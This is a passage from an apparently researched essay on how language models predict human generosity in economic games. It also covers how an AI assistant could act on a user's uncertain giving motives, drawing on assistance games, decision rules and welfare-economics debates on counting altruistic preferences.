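In another set of games, dictators had to give everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed. The altruistic choice was rarest when it was called "boosting" the recipient (5%) and most common when the selfish choice was to "steal" (29%). GPT-4 predicted 36.8% and 55%. It greatly overestimated both rates, but predicted a difference of 18 points between them, compared with the actual 24. It missed several other differences between verbs.

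GPT-4 sometimes explained its estimates. In one reply, it attributed keeping everything to self-interest, equal splits to a norm of fairness, gifts of more than half to a wish to appear generous, and giving everything to extreme generosity or misunderstanding. The reply largely assigned one motive to each size of gift, although several motives could have led to Anna's $5.

The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), added GPT-4o and found that it also underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism. Both models are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed.

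Capraro and his co-authors suggest that human feedback may have made GPT-4 too optimistic about people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. The study tested three families of open models on records from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, predicted people's responses better than versions trained further to become assistants. The average difference was small (an effect size of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions), but in one family it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. These figures cover many kinds of task, so they don't show that the extra training made the models expect more generosity.

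### How models play

How a model plays a game can differ from how it predicts people will play. For example, a chatbot told to play the dictator with $100 might offer half, but predict that most people would offer less.

Several studies find that language models are generous in economic games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models divide money more equally than people do in dictator and ultimatum games, and cooperate more often in prisoner's dilemmas. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, found that some models played much like a selfish person, some played like ordinary people, and others offered more than half.

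*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measured language models' estimates of how trustworthy players in a trust game would be. These estimates helped predict how much the models themselves returned.

Researchers also blur the distinction when they use a model in place of human participants, by telling it to act as a person and treating its choices as predictions of human behaviour. The model's own tendency to choose generously can then distort the results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) notes that simulated people are more cooperative and altruistic than real ones in some studies.

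### Giving a model a motive to act out

One remedy is to give the simulated person a motive. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) did this with the measure that Schwarting's team used for drivers, and this made the models play more like people.

*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) used the games from Charness and Rabin's experiments. Manning and Horton told GPT-4o how much it cared about efficiency, its own payoff and fairness, each on a scale from 1 to 10. They searched for three sets of numbers that together reproduced people's choices in six dictator games, then tested the same numbers on 20 two-stage games. The table shows the average error in the predicted share of people choosing an option, where 1 is the largest possible error. The last column, calculated from the human results, shows the error from guessing 50% every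 time.

| Games | GPT-4o without a motive | GPT-4o with the three motives | Guessing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dictator games, used to choose the numbers | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Two-stage games, first player | 0.52 | 0.17 | About 0.20 |
| Two-stage games, second player | 0.29 | 0.15 | About 0.26 |

The motives helped a lot, but partly because GPT-4o did so badly without them. Without the motives, it chose the same option almost every time in games where people were divided, and a coin flip would have predicted people's choices better. With the motives, it predicted second players' choices clearly better than a coin flip.

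Manning and Horton then invented eight allocation games for three players and recruited 494 people to play them. The motives reduced the error from 0.259 to 0.206. Replacing them with a fondness for the sitcom *New Girl*, a passion for taxidermy and swimming ability did not reduce the error. This suggests that the words for the motives carried useful information, though an error of about 20 percentage points is still large.

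Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) got a more puzzling result in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*. They used 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, including dictator, ultimatum responder and contributor to a public good. They told GPT-4.1 how much altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust to show, and looked for the traits that best reproduced people's choices. The best three were risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust.

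None of these traits gives a dictator a reason to give money to a stranger. The dictator faces no risk, has no opponent to outwit and does not depend on the recipient. Yet mixtures of these traits closely fitted the human choices in most of the games. Fairness was the best single trait for the dictator game, but the model could fit the choices without it once it had enough other ways to vary its answers.

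Jackson's team also tried traits such as liking the colour orange and how much milk a person takes in coffee. Even one such trait fitted individuals better than no trait, because changing its level varied the model's answers and the researchers could then pick the answers closest to each person's. A good fit was harder to get with Manning and Horton's irrelevant traits, because the same three sets of numbers had to fit a whole group in six games at once. The economic traits fitted better overall, but Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish what motivates people.

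The traits also helped predict choices in games that had been held back. The prediction error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the same game, while guessing the choice of a random person gave 1.43 times that model's error.

Other descriptions of people transfer less well. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests profiles of people built from public goods, bargaining and number-choice games. A profile with one well-chosen feature improved predictions when the rules changed within one type of game, and adding more features gave no clear benefit. Using profiles from one type of game to simulate another sometimes gave worse predictions than using no profile.

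### Models trained on experiments

Researchers can also train a model directly on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. When tested on participants left out of the training data, Centaur gave about a 64% probability to what the person did on a typical choice, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. It predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

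Centaur is weaker evidence about generosity than these figures suggest. Its training data mostly cover learning and decision-making, and its developers still plan to add economic games, among other domains. It did predict people's choices in an economic-game study outside its training data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a later model whose training data include 63 studies from psychology and management journals, with other studies reserved for testing.

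Centaur's critics object that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mental mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that if we compare only outputs, a system that thinks as people do and one that doesn't can look equally good.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted individual choices well in one learning task but did poorly when it had to generate a whole series of choices by itself. In a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model outperformed it. However, Binz and his co-authors had found that Centaur behaved realistically when it generated its own choices in three other tasks, and their 2026 study found that it predicted behaviour in new tasks better than the model it was built from.

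A model that predicts behaviour without specifying a mechanism can still help researchers find the mechanism. In a product-comparison experiment, Binz's team looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple theory did not. These choices suggested a revised theory, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did. Researchers could do the same with generosity by looking for gifts that a good predictive model gets right and a model of inequality aversion gets wrong.

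### Testing for the right motive

Accurate prediction does not show that a system represents the right motive. Suppose Oscar splits the money in 80% of his public choices and 20% of his private ones. Two systems that have seen only the public choices could both predict them accurately, even if one treats him as an altruist and the other as someone who wants to look generous.

The altruism model and the image model predict his public choices equally well, with an average penalty of 0.50 on the scale used to score Centaur, where lower is better. On his private choices, the image model still scores 0.50 if the strength of the image motive is set correctly. The altruism model scores 1.33, much worse than the 0.69 for random guessing.

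Researchers could adapt several of the earlier experiments to tell such systems apart:

- **Intentions.** Ask how many responders will reject (8, 2) when the proposer could have offered an equal split, and when no other offer was possible. A system that represents only payoffs will give the same answer twice.
- **Audiences.** Ask how many dictators will pay to leave if the recipient will otherwise learn of the game, and if the recipient will never learn of it. A system that has mistaken image concern for altruism will miss the difference.
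- **Prices.** Ask how many people will give when each dollar is tripled, and how many will pay to stop a stranger from getting ahead. The answers should show whether the system can distinguish altruism from inequality aversion.

GPT-4 greatly overestimated how many people would boost a recipient or refrain from stealing, but it predicted most of the difference between the boosting and stealing versions. This is some evidence that it had learned something about norms, since a system that represented only payoffs would have predicted no difference.

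These tests need new payoffs and new wording, because a language model's training data may include the published results. Manning and Horton's invented games are a good precedent. A system that passed might not reason as people do, but it would at least respond to the factors that distinguish one motive from another.

The tests should also cover individuals. In their 2026 study, Binz's team gave language models each participant's age, education, questionnaire answers and other characteristics, but this barely changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. A model could therefore predict exactly how many people split $10 equally, and correctly explain why most of them do it, but still be poor at explaining why a particular person did.

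## Acting when the motive is uncertain

Uma has given $20 to a food bank every month for a year, each time after someone asked her to. Her AI assistant now handles her accounts. It can send the money automatically, ask her first, or do nothing. Her record fits three motives equally well. The invented numbers below show what each option would be worth to her.

| Uma's motive | Give automatically | Ask first | Do nothing |
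|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Warm glow | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Social pressure | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | −0.33 | 1.67 | 0 |

As with Anna's $5, an automatic transfer suits an altruist but not someone who gives for the warm glow. Being asked to give is a small nuisance to an altruist, but a warm-glow giver enjoys saying yes. If Uma gave only because refusing was unpleasant, an automatic transfer takes money she never wanted to give, and she wouldn't want to be asked either, even though she could refuse.

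### Picking one model or averaging over several

The simplest rule is to act on whichever model fits best. This takes little computation, is easy to explain, and works well when one explanation is much more probable than the others. But suppose the probabilities are 40% for altruism, 35% for warm glow and 25% for pressure. An assistant that assumes altruism will give automatically, which is worth 0.35 on average, when asking would be worth 2. The rule ignores both the 60% chance that altruism is the wrong explanation and the size of the mistakes.

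Averaging takes both into account. If a, w and s are the probabilities of altruism, warm glow and social pressure, then

value of giving automatically = 4a − 5s

value of asking = 3a + 3w − s = 3 − 4s

| Altruism | Warm glow | Pressure | Give automatically | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.33 | 1.67 | Ask |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.30 | 2.60 | Ask |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 3.15 | 2.80 | Give automatically |
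| 10% | 10% | 80% | −3.60 | −0.20 | Do nothing |

Automatic giving is best only when a is more than 3w + 4s. The assistant would have to be more than 75% sure of altruism if warm glow were the only other possible motive, and more than 80% sure if pressure were. Doing nothing is best only when pressure is more than 75% likely.

Averaging requires the numbers in different rows to be on the same scale, a weakness that isn't visible in the table. Multiplying every value in the altruism row by eight would not change what an altruistic Uma prefers, but it would make automatic giving the best option at equal probabilities, by 9 to 8.67. A learner can't tell from her choices which scale is right, because it can explain the same choices with larger values and a lower precision. Designers can reduce the problem by expressing everything in money, as the study of door-to-door fundraising did.

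The list of possible motives also has to include the true one. If Uma gave because a friend ran the food bank, and the friend has left, averaging three wrong models won't help her. But longer lists are harder to work with. *MindZero* (2026) describes a system that infers a user's goals and beliefs from behaviour and uses the probabilities to decide how to help. The full calculation can be intractable because the possible mental states are endless and the system must work out how a person would plan in each one.

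### Acting only when the models agree

A more cautious assistant could act only when acting is at least as good as doing nothing under every model. It wouldn't need probabilities, and it would never leave Uma worse off if one of its models was right. In this example, though, it would never do anything. Asking leaves Uma worse off by 1 if she is pressured, so the assistant would stay silent even if pressure were only 1% likely, and would forgo an average gain of 2.96. Adding more models makes this worse, since each new one can rule out an action.

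*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a similarly cautious robot, which typically loses confidence and chooses not to act when it sees actions its model can't explain. That seems sensible for a robot that could injure someone, but it is probably too strict for an assistant whose worst mistake is an unwelcome question.

A milder rule also needs no probabilities. The assistant works out how far each option could fall short of the best one, then picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Giving automatically is 5 worse than doing nothing if Uma was under pressure. Doing nothing is 4 worse than giving if she is an altruist. Asking is never more than 1 worse than the best option. A designer who distrusted all the probabilities would therefore have a good reason to choose asking, though this rule also needs the rows to be on a common scale.

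### Assistance games

In these examples, the assistant can ask because somebody wrote that option into the table. In an assistance game, the assistant's own objective gives it a reason to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ (theta) describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both know how likely each possible θ is. Because they share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and nobody has to program either goal separately.

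If θ is Uma's motive, the assistant should ask her about it whenever the answer is worth the trouble of asking. She should also choose her actions partly to teach the assistant her motive. The assistant can interpret those actions only if it knows how she chooses them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses that it must know her whole policy, including what she would have done in other circumstances. For example, if she would say yes to any request, the assistant learns little when she says yes to one.

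According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), early assistance games had about ten or fewer reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. This is impressive progress on finding out what a person wants, but it still assumes that the person knows θ, and Uma may not know why she gives.

The definition also leaves out some of the motives that matter most here, because the reward depends on the state of the world and what the players do, but not on what the robot believes about the human. It therefore can't represent someone who cares whether her assistant thinks she is stingy. Designers could add the robot's beliefs to the reward, but then Uma would gain by misleading it, and the argument that she will want to teach it would no longer hold.

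### When the answer is meant to impress

So far, asking has been worth −1 to a pressured Uma because she says no and dislikes having to. But she might sometimes say yes to avoid looking mean. The assistant would then make a gift she doesn't want, which is worth −5 to her.

| Chance that a pressured Uma says yes | Value of asking, at equal probabilities | Asking beats doing nothing if pressure is less likely than | Probability of pressure after a yes |
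|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.67 | 75% | 0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 37.5% | 33% |

(The last column assumes that altruists and warm-glow givers always say yes.)

In the bottom row, Uma says yes whatever her motive, so the assistant learns nothing from her answer. Asking still has a small positive value on average, but only because two of the three possible Umas are happy to give.

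The table also shows why a single yes shouldn't lead to automatic giving. Even if pressured people always refuse, a yes leaves altruism and warm glow equally likely, so automatic giving is worth 2 and asking again next month is worth 3.

People may also adjust to the assistant. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out that people often change their behaviour based on how they think a system works. If Uma realises that each gift makes the next request more likely, she may start refusing requests she would once have accepted.

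*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different payoffs, who can gain by misleading it about what they want. The paper examines a partial remedy in which people first show their preferences by making real choices, so anyone who pretends to prefer something has to accept a worse option. This should work less well when people give out of concern for their image, because a gift impresses others partly because the giver gives something up.

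### Testing instead of asking

If the assistant knew Uma's motive, it would give automatically if she were an altruist, ask her first if she gave for the warm glow, and leave her alone if she gave under pressure. Acting on that knowledge would be worth 2.33 on average, compared with 1.67 for asking every time. A perfect test of her motive is therefore worth at most 0.67 for one gift but up to 8 for a year of monthly gifts, so the assistant could reasonably ask Uma for some effort at the start to learn her motive.

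In active preference learning, a system chooses its own questions. The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. An algorithm like those that choose experiments might find a very good way to tell whether Uma is an altruist or dislikes inequality, but she could welcome an automatic transfer for either reason, so the answer might not change what the assistant does.

A better test would distinguish pressure from Uma's other possible motives without making her refuse anyone. On Monday, the assistant could mention that it will bring up the food bank on Friday unless she clears a box, much as the fundraisers' flyer let households avoid a visit. Suppose Uma would clear the box 80% of the time if her motive were pressure and 10% of the time otherwise. If she clears it, the assistant does nothing. If she leaves it checked, the probability that pressure is her motive falls from 33%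 to 10%, and the assistant asks her about the food bank.

| | Ask without the box | Offer the box first |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured people refuse when asked | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Pressured people always say yes when asked | 0.33 | 1.47 |

The box is useful mainly when people don't answer honestly. It works only if unticking it feels less embarrassing than refusing, so a user who thinks the assistant is judging her may leave it ticked.

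### Doing without motives

The remaining option is to predict what Uma will do and ignore why. The best case for this comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast. Many decisions are like the one about the umbrella. If the assistant only has to keep enough money in Uma's account to cover her usual gifts, her motive is irrelevant. Prediction has also improved a great deal. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, says that machine-learning algorithms can now predict some outcomes, including those of bargaining, better than classic economic models, though this accuracy has a drawback.

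*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), which shares three authors with the umbrella paper, explains where prediction goes wrong. Its example is a smart pantry that learns what you eat and restocks it. You love Doritos and can't stop once a bag is open, so you have always bought a few small bags. The pantry predicts your eating very well but makes you worse off, because it sees how fast the bags go and orders more, in larger sizes.

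An audit of Facebook found that the algorithm that ranks posts gave lower positions to posts by friends of another ethnic group, even after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the content. Yet when users considered the posts deliberately, they valued both groups' posts about equally. The researchers attribute the bias to quick, automatic clicking. The algorithm that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, showed no such pattern.

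Kleinberg et al. argue that more data alone can't solve such problems. It also can't correct a value learner that has the wrong model. A prediction that Uma will give when asked could be correct in all twelve months. But if she had been giving under pressure, and the assistant gave automatically based on that prediction, each correct prediction would cost her 5.

### Which motives deserve weight

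The table at the start counts only what each option is worth to Uma, so it includes the food bank's clients only if she cares about them. Even an assistant that knew her motive perfectly would need some view of how much that motive should count, and it can't get that view from her choices.

The economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism that counts only people's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. His essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes these from manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour. A gift that Uma makes to end an awkward conversation may well reflect a manifest preference but not a true one.

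It may also be more than that, since some people are glad afterwards that an awkward request made them generous. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), discusses a similar difficulty with drug addicts. He would accept an addict's own considered judgement about whether to quit, and he treats seeking medical help as evidence of that judgement. Clearing the box on Monday would be similar evidence about Uma. He adds that he has no right to forcibly stop an alcoholic from drinking, but no duty to buy the next drink either. By analogy, an assistant could decline to automate gifts that Uma seems to resent, without blocking any that she makes herself.

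Harsanyi also excludes some true preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He bases utilitarian duties on goodwill towards everyone, and argues that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help them hurt another out of ill will.

Few people would object to excluding sadism. Envy and resentment are harder to exclude because they can look like a concern for fairness. Ben, who would deny a stranger $3 at no cost to himself, has a negative α, but he may envy the stranger or object to inequality on principle. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 may be resentful, and most people would consider that resentment justified. An assistant would therefore have to solve the identification problem before it could apply Harsanyi's rule.

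### Counting one person's payoff twice

Kind preferences cause trouble too when a system adds people up. Suppose Vera cares only about her own payoff, v. Walter cares about his own payoff, z, and gives Vera's half as much weight. The sum of their utilities is

v + (z + v/2) = 1.5v + z

Vera's payoff counts one and a half times because Walter is fond of her. If a system used this sum to divide $100 between them, and each person's benefit from money followed a logarithmic curve, Vera would get $60 and Walter $40. If Walter disliked her instead, with a weight of −1/2, she would get about $33. If five friends each felt about Vera as Walter does, her payoff would count 3.5 times, and she would get about $78 if the system divided the $100 between her and a stranger nobody was fond of.

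Rescaling Walter's utility doesn't solve this. In the two-weight formula, the weights add up to one, so his α and β are both 1/3. The sum then counts Vera's payoff 4/3 times and Walter's 2/3, so she gets $67. Nobody now has more than one unit of influence, but Walter has in effect given a third of his to Vera.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a general objection to sums of this kind. According to the entry *Preference* in the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, he distinguished personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. Our wishes to be rich ourselves should count, but my wish that you be poor should not. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences was a form of double counting that denied people equal consideration.

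The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed with Dworkin in a 1979 essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino, 1992). In one of Dworkin's examples, some people want a swimming pool to use, and others who don't swim support it for the swimmers' sake. Hart replied that each person's preference still counts once, and that ignoring the non-swimmers would be "undercounting". He pointed out that the support of heterosexuals with nothing to gain may have been decisive when England reformed its law on homosexuality in 1967. He thought that if hostile preferences are objectionable, it is because of what they demand, not because they concern other people.

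Hart's reply works well for votes, because each person has only one. It also has some force when applied to the rescaled sum, in which Walter uses part of his own influence for Vera. It is much weaker for the original sum, where Walter's affection gives the pair a total of 2.5 units of influence. In both versions, people get more because others love them, which is hard to defend as a principle for dividing public money.

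Excluding every external preference also causes a problem. Michael Winger, a lawyer, wrote to The New York Review of Books that arguments for a welfare programme, or for any form of charity, must depend on such preferences. This seems too strong. A welfare programme can be justified by the needs of the people it helps, and their wish for food is a personal preference. But his objection does apply to Uma's gifts, because a rule that ignored external preferences would leave an altruist with no reason to give.

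### Is concern for others part of one's own good?

One reply to Dworkin is that caring about other people isn't external to a person's life. If a man's daughter falls ill, his own life goes worse. Harsanyi reports that the philosophers Derek Parfit, James Griffin and T. M. Scanlon would limit a person's utility to what significantly affects that person's own life, but would include the well-being of family and close friends.

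By 1992 Harsanyi wanted to exclude all external preferences, kind or cruel, from social utility. But he thought altruism was real. He argued that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and that it would be absurd to say they are seeking their own pleasure. These two views are consistent because the children's happiness already counts towards social utility.

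The economist Ng, replying to Harsanyi, would count only each person's own welfare in social evaluation, and would ignore concern for others that doesn't affect how well the person's own life goes. Uma's warm glow would count, because she feels it, but a completely selfless concern for the hungry would not. This seems to reverse the usual moral ranking of her motives, but it is less strange than it sounds, because a selfless Uma wants only that the hungry eat, and their meals are already counted.

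### The economists' version of the dispute

Governments face this problem whenever they ask people what a public project is worth to them. In a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. A government that uses such answers in a cost–benefit analysis has to decide whether to include the extra amount.

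*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) illustrates the danger with two flatmates, Alice and Bob, who can rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. The apartment has a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits seem to total $300, which would justify the extra rent.

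If they split the extra rent, however, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and loses $25. Each also minds the other's loss half as much as their own, so each is $37.50 worse off in all. The sum of $300 included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but left out her regret at his higher rent. Whether we count both or neither, they should move only if the extra rent is below $200.

Bergstrom proves a more general version. If people are purely altruistic, meaning that they care about others' well-being as those others see it, a project whose private benefits exceed its cost can always be paid for in a way that leaves everyone better off. A project that fails this test can still please everyone, because some people will gladly lose a little so that someone they love can gain.

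Bergstrom reports that Paul Milgrom would likewise count only private values, while Michael Hanemann objected that an altruistic reason for valuing something is as legitimate as any other. Their views may be closer than they seem. Hanemann is surely right that altruistic values are real, but the story of Alice and Bob shows that counting altruists' pleasure in each other's benefits, without their displeasure at each other's costs, can leave both worse off.

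The right method also depends on the kind of altruism. Michael Jones-Lee showed that if people care specifically about others' safety, rather than about everything others want, the correct figure lies between the private value and the full altruistic one. With this kind of altruism, Alice would be glad of a safer road for Bob but wouldn't care how much he paid for it.

Survey questions often leave respondents' motives and assumptions unclear. Bergstrom quotes one that asks how much a household would pay to increase the number of whooping cranes by 10%. An altruist might name a large sum if she thought the cranes depended on her alone, and a much smaller one if she thought everyone like her would pay the same tax. Bergstrom thinks analysts need the second figure. When another team later asked people who had offered to pay for wildlife why they had done so, about 40% said they wanted to do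 their fair share. Others liked knowing that the animals would survive, or enjoyed having contributed to a good cause. These motives are roughly a norm, concern for the outcome and warm glow, and the dollar figure alone had not distinguished them.

*Citizen Preferences and BCA* proposes asking people what they would pay if they didn't know which member of society they would be. Its model includes altruistic preferences and weights everyone's equally. The method removes the advantage of being loved by others, if people can really imagine being somebody else.

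### One user, many users and the assistant's role

Double counting arises only when a system adds up several people's utilities. An assistant that spends Uma's own money for her has nobody else's utility to add, so it can give her altruism full weight. A system that divides public funds should usually count each person's own payoff once and leave out their friends' feelings about it. Spite needs a different rule, because Harsanyi's argument applies even with a single user. If Ben tells his assistant to stop a stranger from receiving $3, the clarity of his wishes doesn't oblige anyone to help him.

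In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the starting point of all these rules. They reject the idea that a system should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, whether those of the one person it serves or an aggregate of those of the many people it serves. They argue that preferences aren't basic, because preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They would instead align a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected could agree on.

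*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system. If the assistant asks Uma every month and she gradually comes to like giving, it will have satisfied a preference it helped to create. Measuring how well the assistant satisfies her stated wishes can't show whether it respected or moulded her.

A standard based on the assistant's role would settle part of Uma's case without any theory of her motives. A good bookkeeper doesn't give away a client's money without instructions, however generous the client has been. By following the same rule, the assistant would lose a little if Uma turned out to be an altruist, but it would avoid the worst outcome in the table.

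It is harder to decide whether an assistant should ever bring up giving, and whoever writes the standard has to ask why people give. On Uma's numbers, asking every user is better than staying silent if fewer than 37.5% of them are under pressure and unable to refuse. Among the hospital's donors in the Chicago fundraising study, that share would be 25% if it includes only those who would otherwise have given nothing, and 48% if it includes everyone who was not glad of the visit. The policy could therefore do more good than harm or the reverse, depending on who is counted.
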